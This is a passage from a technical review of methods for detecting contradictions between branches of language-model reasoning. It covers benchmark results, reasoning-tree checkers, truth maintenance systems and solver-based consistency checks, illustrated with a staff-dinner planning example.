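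The prompt asked for the relation between two places and told the model to answer "inconsistent" if the information was contradictory. Over 380 samples, the success rates were:

| Model | Contradictions noticed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.4% |
| o1-mini | 91.3% |
| o4-mini | 99.0% |

The last three are reasoning models, and o1-mini and o4-mini are from OpenAI. All the inputs were contradictory, so the test did not measure false alarms, and a model that always answered "inconsistent" would have scored 100%.

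Models do much worse when the prompt doesn't mention contradictions. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave sixteen open models a chain of rules such as "If X0 then X1" and "If X1 then X2", continuing to X5, with nonsense words in place of these labels. The prompt also stated that X0 holds and that X2 is false, then asked whether X5 is true. No two or three of these statements conflict, and the contradiction appears only when X0, the first two rules and "X2 is false" are combined. The expected answer was "Indeterminate", rather than "True" or "False".

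Seven of the models were trained to follow instructions and answer briefly. Six of them never gave the expected answer, and the seventh gave it once in 320 tries. Yet all seven correctly followed a consistent chain of 128 rules every time. The nine reasoning models gave the expected answer 7.5% to 72.5% of the time. The prompt didn't tell the models to use "Indeterminate" for conflicting rules, so some may have noticed the conflict and answered "True" anyway. A model merging conflicting branches without such an instruction would presumably also write an answer without mentioning the conflict.

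The position of the contradiction also mattered, but the effect differed between models. A small reasoning model, a Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, gave the expected answer in 90% of trials when "X2 is false" came after the chain and 55% when it came before. Two larger models did better when it came first. These figures are rough, with 20 trials per condition, but they suggest that the order in which a program lists the branches could affect whether the merge catches a conflict.

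More realistic text produces similar failures. In a test described in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), researchers hid two conflicting facts in a longer text and asked models a question that either fact would answer. In texts of about 1,000 words, almost every reply gave one answer and left out the other. In texts of about 25,000 words, some models more often gave neither. The prompt asked for only a name, which discourages mentioning a conflict, but models still missed most conflicts in the tests where the researchers removed that instruction. According to *Who's Who* (2024), models handle conflicts better when more of the answers in a text disagree, so a lone conflict between two branches may be especially hard for them.

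Detection rates are highest when the prompt points directly at the possible conflict. GPT-5.1 only had to judge one pair at a time, and it confirmed 76 of the 92 planted conflicts that reached it in the local government's policies. The model dates from late 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better.

### ARBOR: rebuilding the state of the reasoning

Two recent instruments look for contradictions inside a model's written reasoning. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, rebuild the reasoning as a tree and check each step against what the model had already established. They used three kinds of problem: logic puzzles about who lives in which house, the Game of 24, and planning tasks such as stacking blocks. ARBOR works in three stages:

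1. A model, Qwen3.8-27B, labels each step with one of seven operations, such as deriving a result, assuming a hypothesis, checking a result or closing a branch. It also writes the step's content in a fixed format, so that "Bob lives in the fifth house" and "house 5's name is Bob" become the same entry.
2. An ordinary program adds the step to the tree. Each point in the tree stores the state at that stage, such as the houses filled in so far or the numbers left to use.
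3. The program compares the step with that state and applies fixed definitions of eleven failures.

In some of these failures, the model repeats itself or abandons a good branch too early. Three kinds involve contradictions. In an infeasible derivation, the model derives a result that its established results don't permit. In a false verdict, it records a check outcome that contradicts those established results. In a premature finalization, it commits to an answer that contradicts them or the task itself.

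In one logic puzzle, Qwen3-8B split the problem into two cases at step 66 and contradicted its assumption for Case 1 at step 90. ARBOR flagged step 90. A process reward model, which is trained to score individual steps, accepted step 90 and instead flagged step 112, where Qwen3-8B correctly retracted the mistake.

Four language model researchers then read a sample of flagged steps. They could judge 176 of ARBOR's flags and confirmed 110 of them (63%). In the failure group that includes contradictions, they confirmed 78% of ARBOR's flags, compared with 9% of the process reward model's. They confirmed only 32% of the flags for abandoned branches, which are hard to judge from the text alone.

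The labelling stage is less certain. Its labels matched a reference set for at least 89% of the steps on each task, under a lenient rule that ignores differences the program doesn't need. But Li and colleagues also used that set to develop the labeller, and they had not finished reviewing its labels on new texts. Where steps had extracted content, it matched the reference exactly 78% to 85% of the time. If a program extracts each claim correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it extracts both conflicting claims correctly only 64% of the time.

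ARBOR also reports that, on every task, Qwen3-8B's later checks caught fewer than a third of its infeasible derivations, and that most wrong answers depended on such a derivation.

ARBOR examines one text at a time, and its tree contains only the branches the model opened within that text. To compare branches from separate texts, a builder would have to extract claims from all of them in a shared format and record which branch each claim came from. The builder would also have to mark which branches are alternatives, such as two cases of a puzzle, because those are supposed to disagree. Branches that plan the venue and the catering for one dinner, by contrast, should be consistent.

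Detecting a contradiction is in one respect easier than judging whether a branch was worth keeping. ARBOR needs the puzzle's solution or a planning program to make that judgment, but two branches with different guest counts contradict each other whichever count is right. The shared format is the harder requirement. Li and colleagues wrote one for each task and limit their method to problems with checkable answers and a finite number of possibilities, which excludes most reports and plans.

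### AbductionBench: a judge that reads the whole chain

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as the judge, so it doesn't need a fixed format. The task in its 27 sets of problems is to find the best explanation of some evidence, such as a diagnosis, the cause of a computer fault or the culprit in a mystery. One prompt splits a chain of thought into steps, and another has gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, count several features of the chain, including "unresolved contradictions".

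A step counts as an unresolved contradiction if a later step contradicts it and the model never acknowledges or resolves the conflict. Two such steps in a chain of ten give a score of 0.2. A step doesn't count if the model writes "wait, that can't be right" and corrects itself.

Across eight models, chains that ended in a wrong answer had more unresolved contradictions than chains that ended in a right one, starting from the first steps. Salimi and colleagues call this the earliest signal of an eventual error. But it can't be used to predict errors early, because the judge has to read the later steps to find out whether they contradict a claim in the first.

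The measure also has weaker support than ARBOR's flags. The team read random samples of the judge's output and revised the prompts, but did not evaluate the judge systematically. Their own example is doubtful. In a mystery about a stolen book, GPT-5.6-Luna names Rusty as the thief in its first sentence and interprets all the evidence to fit, although the culprit is Uncle Ezra. The model sticks to an unsupported claim, but it's hard to find two statements in the chain that contradict each other.

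The definition would need a small change to work across branches. Parallel branches have no "later" step, so the judge would look for a claim in one branch that conflicts with a claim in another, then check whether the merged answer acknowledges the conflict. The judge would also have to read all the branches together, which brings back the problem of many pairs in one long prompt. Someone would need to measure its accuracy on examples where the conflicts are already known before trusting its counts.

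### A test with a planted conflict

A builder can find out how a particular merge handles contradictions by planting one. The staff dinner from earlier would work as follows:

1. Write branches that agree, with 120 guests in both the venue branch and the catering branch. Merge them 100 times. Any conflict that the output flags about the guests is a false alarm.
2. Change the venue branch to 80 guests, along with everything that depends on the number, such as the hall and its price. Each branch should still make sense alone.
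3. Merge the changed branches 100 times, shuffling their order each time.
4. Sort the outputs by what happened to the conflict.

| Outcome | What the merged plan contains |
|---|---|
| Flags it | A note that the branches disagree on 80 or 120 guests |
| Silently picks a side | 120 meals and a hall for 120, with no mention of 80 |
| Keeps both | 120 meals in a hall for 80 |

A few outputs may drop both numbers and need their own row. A program can search for the numbers, but a person should read a sample, because the search can't distinguish a plan that flags the conflict from one that includes both numbers without flagging it. For plans that pick a side, it helps to record which branch the model chose and where that branch appeared in the prompt. If the model usually chooses the last branch, it is probably choosing by position.

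If 20 of 100 merges flag the conflict, the true rate is probably between 13% and 29%. If 4 of 20 do, it could be anywhere from 8% to 42%. These rates apply to only one conflict, so the builder would learn more about the merge in general by testing ten different conflicts with ten merges each. Sami and colleagues planted conflicts that are a useful model. They changed numbers, deadlines, procedures and who has the final say, and reworded each planted clause to match its new document so that the two sides didn't share the same words. One of the ten should be a conflict like the one about Hall A and Hall B, which no pair of claims reveals.

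The builder can then repeat the test with a different merge prompt. *WikiContradict* (2024) includes one prompt with a direct question about whether two passages contain conflicting information and another with an instruction to give an answer that reflects everything in them. If the direct question raises the number of flags from 20 to 80 without adding false alarms on the branches that agree, asking it in a separate call before the merge may be enough. If the model still keeps both numbers, the builder should check whether the prompt includes the guest count.

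## Keeping an explicit record of claims

Unless a program stores the contradictions it finds before one merge, it has to repeat the whole search before the next. An explicit record stores each claim, the grounds for it and the claims it conflicts with. Graph of thoughts stores only whole thoughts and their scores, so it has nowhere to put this information. AI researchers worked out how to keep such records decades before language models, for programs that reasoned with hand-written rules.

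### Truth maintenance

A truth maintenance system tracks which conclusions another program should currently accept. Jon Doyle published an influential design in 1979. In *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), de Kleer proposed a version better suited to rival lines of reasoning.

Both designs divide the work between two programs, a problem solver and a record. The problem solver contains the subject knowledge and draws the conclusions. For each conclusion, it sends the record a justification, which lists the claims that led to the conclusion. The record stores claims as symbols without interpreting them, so it can't detect that "the event is in Hall A" conflicts with "the event is in Hall B" until the problem solver reports the conflict.

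In Doyle's design, every claim is either "in" (accepted) or "out", and the claims that are in have to be consistent. When a contradiction appears, the system follows the justifications back to the assumptions behind it and marks one of them "out", along with any conclusion that has no other support. An ordinary backtracking search instead undoes its latest choice, even if that choice had nothing to do with the contradiction.

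Storing justifications also saves work. In one of de Kleer's examples, x, y and z can each be 0 or 1, and each value needs a long calculation. The result for y must differ from the results for x and z. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 calculations. Ordinary backtracking takes 14, but only six are necessary, one for each value of each variable. The other eight are avoidable, because the search repeats earlier calculations and runs into contradictions it has already found.

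Doyle's system accepts only one consistent set of claims at a time, so it can't easily compare two possible solutions. De Kleer needed to do this to find faults in electronic circuits. The program assumes that every component works and predicts what the measurements should be. If a prediction is wrong, at least one of the components it depends on is faulty, and the program has to reason about several components that might be faulty at once.

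De Kleer's system gives each claim a label listing the sets of assumptions that are enough to derive it. A set of assumptions that leads to a contradiction is a "nogood", and the system never combines all of those assumptions again.

#### The hall, step by step

Suppose three branches each make one claim about an event. Let R be the assumption that the rule "more than 100 guests means Hall B" is right, G the assumption that there are 120 guests, and H the assumption that the event is in Hall A. Any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not.

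1. The program enters the three claims. Their labels are {R}, {G} and {H}.
2. The problem solver applies the rule to the 120 guests and concludes that the event is in Hall B. The record joins the labels of the two claims it used, so "Hall B" gets the label {R, G}.
3. The problem solver reports that one event can't be in both halls. The record joins {R, G} with {H} and stores {R, G, H} as a nogood.
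4. From then on, the record rejects any conclusion that needs all three assumptions. It still allows any two.

| Assumptions kept | Resulting plan |
|---|---|
| R and G | 120 guests in Hall B |
| R and H | Hall A, with at most 100 guests |
| G and H | 120 guests in Hall A, breaking the rule |

The record shows what each plan would affect, but not which plan is better. An order for 120 meals has the label {G}, so it is still needed if the hall changes. A coach to Hall A has the label {H}, so it has to be dropped if the event moves.

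A claim can have several independent grounds. If a fourth branch reports that Hall A is closed for repairs, which also implies "Hall B", the label of "Hall B" becomes {R, G} or {C}, where C is the closure. The record also gets a second nogood, {C, H}. If the guest count later turns out to be wrong, the closure still supports "Hall B".

The labels do not depend on the order in which the claims arrive. This is an advantage over a running summary, where a wrong claim that arrives first can bias how a model interprets everything after it.

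Rival branches can share such a record because a nogood blocks only the conclusions that combine conflicting assumptions. The amount of computation depends on how many combinations of assumptions the system has to consider. With n assumptions there are 2ⁿ possible combinations, which is over a million for n = 20. De Kleer still considered 1,000 assumptions practical, because in most problems small nogoods rule out nearly all the combinations. In some problems, though, the labels can grow explosively.

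The design also requires the problem solver to recognise when two claims are the same and give them a single entry. A hand-written program can do this by putting every claim in a standard form, but a language model has to recognise that "120 guests" and "ten full tables of twelve" may be the same fact.

### Explanations weighed by a solver

*Maieutic Prompting* (2022) is an early method that combines a language model's text with a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once. It answers true-or-false questions in four steps:

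1. The model writes one explanation of why the statement would be true and another of why it would be false.
2. It does the same for the explanations, which produces a tree.
3. The method gives each explanation a weight for how firmly the model believes it, and gives each link a weight for how well the two statements it joins fit together.
4. The solver looks for the assignment of "true" and "false" that satisfies the largest total weight. This is a weighted version of a standard problem called MAX-SAT.

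Suppose the statement is "A candle keeps burning in a sealed jar", and the model's tree has one explanation on each side.

| Constraint | Weight |
|---|---|
| The wax keeps feeding the flame | 0.6 |
| If it does, the candle keeps burning | 0.4 |
| The flame uses up the oxygen | 0.9 |
| If it does, the candle goes out | 0.8 |

Answering "true" breaks at least one of the last two constraints, for a penalty of at least 0.8, while answering "false" breaks one of the first two, for a penalty of only 0.4. The solver therefore answers "false", and it can still accept both explanations.

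The solver finds the best total for the weights the model supplies, so an error with a high weight can override a correct claim even when the solver works correctly. If the model had given 0.95 to each of the first two constraints, for example, answering "false" would lose 0.95 and answering "true" only 0.8, so the solver would return the wrong answer.

Having a separate model also compare explanations from different branches of the tree raised accuracy from 65.6% to 72.5%. However, the experiment used true-or-false questions and a 2022 model, and the branches were explanations of a statement rather than steps towards a solution.

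### A graph of claims

Guha and colleagues propose a more general record, the epistemic state graph. It has three kinds of points: claims, partial answers, and open questions that the system has identified but not settled. Three kinds of link join them:

- A support link runs from a claim to another claim or a partial answer that it backs up.
- A requirement link runs from a claim or partial answer to an open question that it depends on.
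- A contradiction link joins two claims that can't both be true on the current evidence.

Every claim and link in the graph has a confidence between 0 and 1, and every claim has a source. When new evidence arrives, an expansion step adds claims and links. A consolidation step then merges duplicate claims and resolves each contradiction by removing or weakening the claim with the lower confidence. The graph counts as consistent when no contradiction link joins two claims whose confidence is above a chosen threshold.

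In the hall example, suppose the rule has confidence 0.9, the guest count 0.8 and Hall A 0.6. The system derives Hall B with confidence 0.7 and adds a contradiction link between the two halls. If the threshold is 0.5, consolidation might lower Hall A's confidence to 0.4, and the system would then switch the plan to Hall B.

The result is worse if the branch that chose Hall A had misread a booking form and was 95% confident. Consolidation would then weaken Hall B, even though the rule and the guest count are both right. The graph would count as consistent because no contradiction link would join two confident claims, but the rule, the guest count and Hall A would all still be above the threshold, and they can't all be true. De Kleer's nogoods avoid this because they can contain any number of assumptions, while a contradiction link joins only two claims.

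#### The order-gap

Guha and colleagues use the same record to decide when to stop reasoning. If the system consolidates before reading the next piece of evidence, it may end up in a different state than if it reads first. The order-gap is the distance between these two states. A large gap suggests that new evidence still matters, while a small gap suggests that the system has settled. In a tree or graph of thoughts, a small gap would be a reason to stop adding branches.

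In the synthetic example, the system's confidence starts at 0.20 and its uncertainty at 0.80. The first piece of evidence is barely relevant and raises the confidence by 5% of its distance from 1. Consolidation multiplies the uncertainty by 0.9 × (1 − confidence).

- If the system reads first, its confidence rises to 0.24 and its uncertainty falls to 0.9 × 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.547.
- If it consolidates first, its uncertainty falls to 0.9 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.576, and its confidence then rises to 0.24.

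The gap is 0.576 − 0.547 = 0.029. The next two pieces of evidence are relevant and give gaps of 0.131 and 0.043. The fourth is barely relevant again and gives 0.001. The system stops when the average of the last two gaps falls below 0.025, which happens after the fourth piece, with a confidence of 0.718. A fifth piece would have raised it only to 0.732.

The rule depends on the order of the evidence. If a second barely relevant piece had come before the two relevant ones, the first two gaps would have been 0.029 and 0.019. Their average is 0.024, so the system would have stopped with a confidence of 0.278 before reaching either relevant piece. Guha and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which the system never samples the relevant evidence.

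### Checking a set of answers with a solver

The best measurements of an explicit record come from Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*. They wrote 390 case files, each containing facts and rules about something like a schedule, an access policy or an investigation. The files come with 2,450 sets of about five linked questions. A model must answer each question with "entailed" (the file proves the statement), "contradicted" (the file rules it out) or "unknown".

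A model can get most of these answers right and still contradict itself. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers that Meeting A may overlap Meeting B, and later that Room 1 stays within its capacity whenever meetings overlap. Given the limits in the case file, these answers can't both be true.

Their method keeps the answers in a record that a solver can read:

1. After each answer, the model translates it into a commitment, which is a short logical formula. "Entailed" commits it to the statement and "contradicted" to its opposite, while "unknown" commits it to nothing.
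2. A solver checks whether the case file and all the commitments so far can hold together. If they can, the program moves to the next question.
3. If they can't, the solver returns a subset of the commitments that already clash with the case file. This is called an unsat core. In the example it would contain the two answers about meetings and leave out the unrelated ones.
4. The program gives the model that subset and prompts it for a repair. The model can change the current answer, weaken its formula or withdraw earlier answers, and the solver checks the result.
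5. After two failed repairs, the program drops the commitment and changes the current answer to "unknown".

The main measure is the share of question sets whose answers can all be true together. The table shows it for the five models tested with every method. All five have open weights and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

| Model | Direct answers | Vote over 20 samples | Solver check | Check and repair |
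|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 63% | 88% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52% | 60% | 85% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 62% | 86% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 57% | 83% | 90% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 46% | 53% | 80% | 88% |

Voting helped little because it settles each question separately, so the winning answers can still contradict each other. The differences in accuracy were much smaller. The next table gives the range over the same five models, with running time relative to direct answers.

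| Method | Answers right | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 74–80% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 78–84% | 1.15–1.18 |
| Vote over 20 samples | 80–86% | 2.55–2.75 |
| Solver check | 76–82% | 1.26–1.33 |
| Check and repair | 79–85% | 1.44–1.58 |

Check and repair was one point less accurate than the vote on every model, and four or five points more accurate than direct answers. It probably saves a larger share of tokens than of time. The vote needs 20 full chains for each question, and it takes less than three times as long only because a computer can generate many of them at once.

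Salla and colleagues also measured what each part of the loop contributed, averaged over the five models, and most of the gain came from the check. Without a solver, 52% of the question sets were consistent. Checking, and falling back to "unknown" after a clash, raised this to 84%. Prompting the model to try again raised it to 88%, and showing it which commitments clashed raised it to 91%.

#### What the scores leave open

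The consistency score is not fully independent of the loop, because the same solver produces the score and checks each answer for clashes before the loop accepts it. A high score therefore partly reflects that the loop finished. The score also applies to the translated formulas, so two conflicting answers can count as consistent if the model mistranslated one of them.

The program could also avoid contradictions by answering "unknown" more often, since that answer can't conflict with anything. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. The check alone made about 30% more of the question sets consistent, and it resolves a contradiction by changing an answer to "unknown". With five questions per set, that should raise the share of "unknown" answers by about six percentage points, unless other answers changed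 from "unknown" to something else.

The team checked the translation step by hand, but the text reports 8 failures in 100 cases and the accompanying table reports 12 in 160. Both give an accuracy of about 92%. If translation errors were independent, all five answers in a set would be right about 66% of the time (0.92⁵). The paper also gives two accuracy figures for DeepSeek-R1's direct answers, 80% in one table and 68% in another.

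The team reports that the program fell back to "unknown" after every recorded translation failure, so the worst result was a missing answer. A well-formed but wrong formula is more dangerous because the solver will accept it without reporting an error. The hand check covers too few cases to show how rare such formulas are.

When choosing a repair, the program first looks for the one that withdraws the fewest earlier answers. This keeps the record stable but makes early mistakes harder to correct. If the model answers the second question wrongly and the fifth correctly, and the two answers clash, the program changes the fifth because doing so withdraws no earlier answer. Allowing the program to withdraw earlier answers raised consistency only from 89% to 91% and accuracy from 80% to 81%.

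A consistent set of answers can still be wrong. If each of five answers is right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, all five are right only 44% of the time, but they are consistent far more often than that.

These experiments test linked questions, not branches of one search. The paper's closest equivalent to branches is an optional method, for which it reports no results. The model samples several answers to a question, the solver discards every answer that contradicts the record, and the program takes a vote on the rest. Suppose the model answers 11 times out of 20 that the meetings can overlap and 9 times that they can't, but an earlier answer rules out an overlap. The filtered vote returns the minority answer instead of the majority one, and is right only if the earlier answer was.

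### Records that agents keep

Several systems from 2026 repurpose the older idea to find out what else has to change when a claim fails. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) does this for conversations by linking each claim to the claims it depends on. When someone withdraws a premise, the program removes every claim that depends on it, directly or through other claims, and a proof guarantees that it removes nothing else. The proof covers only the recorded links, so a claim whose link is missing stays after its premise is withdrawn.

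*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) applies the idea to an agent's memory, where a verdict can become wrong long after the agent stored it. For example, an agent may store the verdict that a hall is suitable when the guest list has 80 names, and the list may later grow. If the memory records what each verdict depends on, the agent can recheck only the verdicts affected by a change. In the main setting, this was nearly as safe as rechecking everything and took 37% fewer verification calls. This result holds only to the extent that the model wrote down its reasons.

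Truth maintenance assumes that the justifications are correct, and *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) points out that language models don't reliably supply correct ones. A model's written reasoning can misrepresent what caused its answer, and sometimes the reasoning can be deleted without changing the answer. For example, a model that chose Hall B because it is the usual choice might record the guest count as its reason. If the guest count then changed, truth maintenance would withdraw Hall B for a reason that never mattered. Asking a second model whether the evidence supports Hall B doesn't solve the problem, because evidence can support a claim even if the first model didn't rely on it.

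Even with perfect justifications, removing a claim can take a lot of computation. If the claim has several grounds, the program has to break all of them. Finding the smallest set of deletions that does this is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

A ledger in *AutoResearch* (2026), a system of agents that automates research work, records which evidence supports each claim. It matches the older systems in tracing support, so it can withdraw a claim when the evidence for it fails. But it has no nogoods, so it can't record that two claims conflict, and it can't hold several alternative sets of assumptions. The paper describes an error in which a second, mislabelled link between a claim and a piece of evidence replaces the first link instead of adding an alternative. The ledger then withdraws a claim that it should have kept.

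According to *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026), a record that accepts an update only if all the claims behind it have passed their checks prevents one kind of damage, but it can also withhold useful updates whose support nobody has certified yet.

### Putting a record inside a search

Some recent tree searches compare branches, but they look for duplicates rather than contradictions. *Chopping Trees* (2025) groups steps with similar meanings and keeps only one from each group. This cut the number of thoughts explored by 85–90% and made the search up to 2.3 times as fast, with accuracy typically within 5% of the strongest alternative. In *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026), a model judges whether each new state adds anything to the earlier ones, and the program prunes it if not. Good configurations cut token use by a factor of up to 20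 at the same performance, but results varied a lot between configurations, and the model mostly just detected duplicates.

Both methods already spend compute comparing branches, and they could check for conflicts in the same step. They would need a different measure, though, because a similarity measure can mark a claim and its denial as duplicates.

A builder could also add nogoods to a tree search. In the original crossword experiments, the program can detect the clash between "tasks" in the first row and "motor" in the second within each branch, but it doesn't carry that result over to other branches. If three other rows have two candidate words each, the same pair can turn up with eight different fillings, and the evaluator may have to reject it eight times. If the search stored the pair as a nogood, the evaluator would have to reject it only once.

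The saving depends on the evaluator being right. When GPT-4 rejected a board over a rare word it didn't recognise, each mistake removed only one state, whereas a mistaken nogood would remove every branch that contains the pair. It would be safer to record the reason for each nogood ("no word fits tm___") so that the program could recheck it, for instance against a dictionary, before relying on it widely.

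In a graph of thoughts, the record would include a label for each thought, listing the assumptions behind it. Before sending two thoughts to the model to merge, the program would join their labels and look for a nogood in the result. If it found one, the prompt could name the assumptions that clash, much as the repair prompt does in the work by Salla and colleagues. For the staff dinner, the labels would contain "80 guests" and "120 guests" if the venue branch had recorded its guest count.

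It is therefore safer to have each branch list its assumptions as it works than to extract them from its finished text. As Cai and colleagues point out, processing a text can't by itself recover information the text has dropped. The model may still leave out assumptions it doesn't notice it is making.

### When a record is worth keeping

The simplest useful record is a table of the entries that several branches share, such as the number of guests, the date and the budget. Each branch fills in its own column, and an ordinary program compares the values in each row, without a solver. If 80 claims from eight branches fall into 40 rows with two claims each, the program makes 40 comparisons instead of 2,800. For the staff dinner, one row for the number of guests would be enough. The main weakness is sorting the claims into the right rows, since two branches may use different names for the same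 entry, or the same name for different ones.

A solver is worth the extra trouble when rules link several claims at once, as in timetables, room allocations, access permissions and software settings. These tasks resemble those Salla and colleagues tested, and their rules translate easily into logic or arithmetic. A solver can also catch the three-way conflict about the hall, which comparing rows would miss unless some branch had worked out that the event must be in Hall B.

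Many claims are hard to translate into constraints. "The customer seemed unhappy" has no exact opposite, and "the hall is probably too small" needs probabilities, which Salla and colleagues leave to future work. The solver may also take too long on a large set of constraints. Their program stops after 30 seconds and returns "unknown".

Recording the grounds for each claim is useful in work that lasts long enough for its premises to change, such as maintaining an agent's memory or running a long research project. For a question that takes a few minutes, it may be simpler to rerun the whole search when a premise turns out to be wrong.

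A record of claims adds little when the branches propose competing short answers, because a vote or a selector returns only one of them. It also adds little in puzzles that already have an exact state, except to carry a contradiction from one branch to another. For an essay, a record of names, dates and figures can reveal conflicts between them, but someone still has to read the essay to judge whether the argument is coherent.
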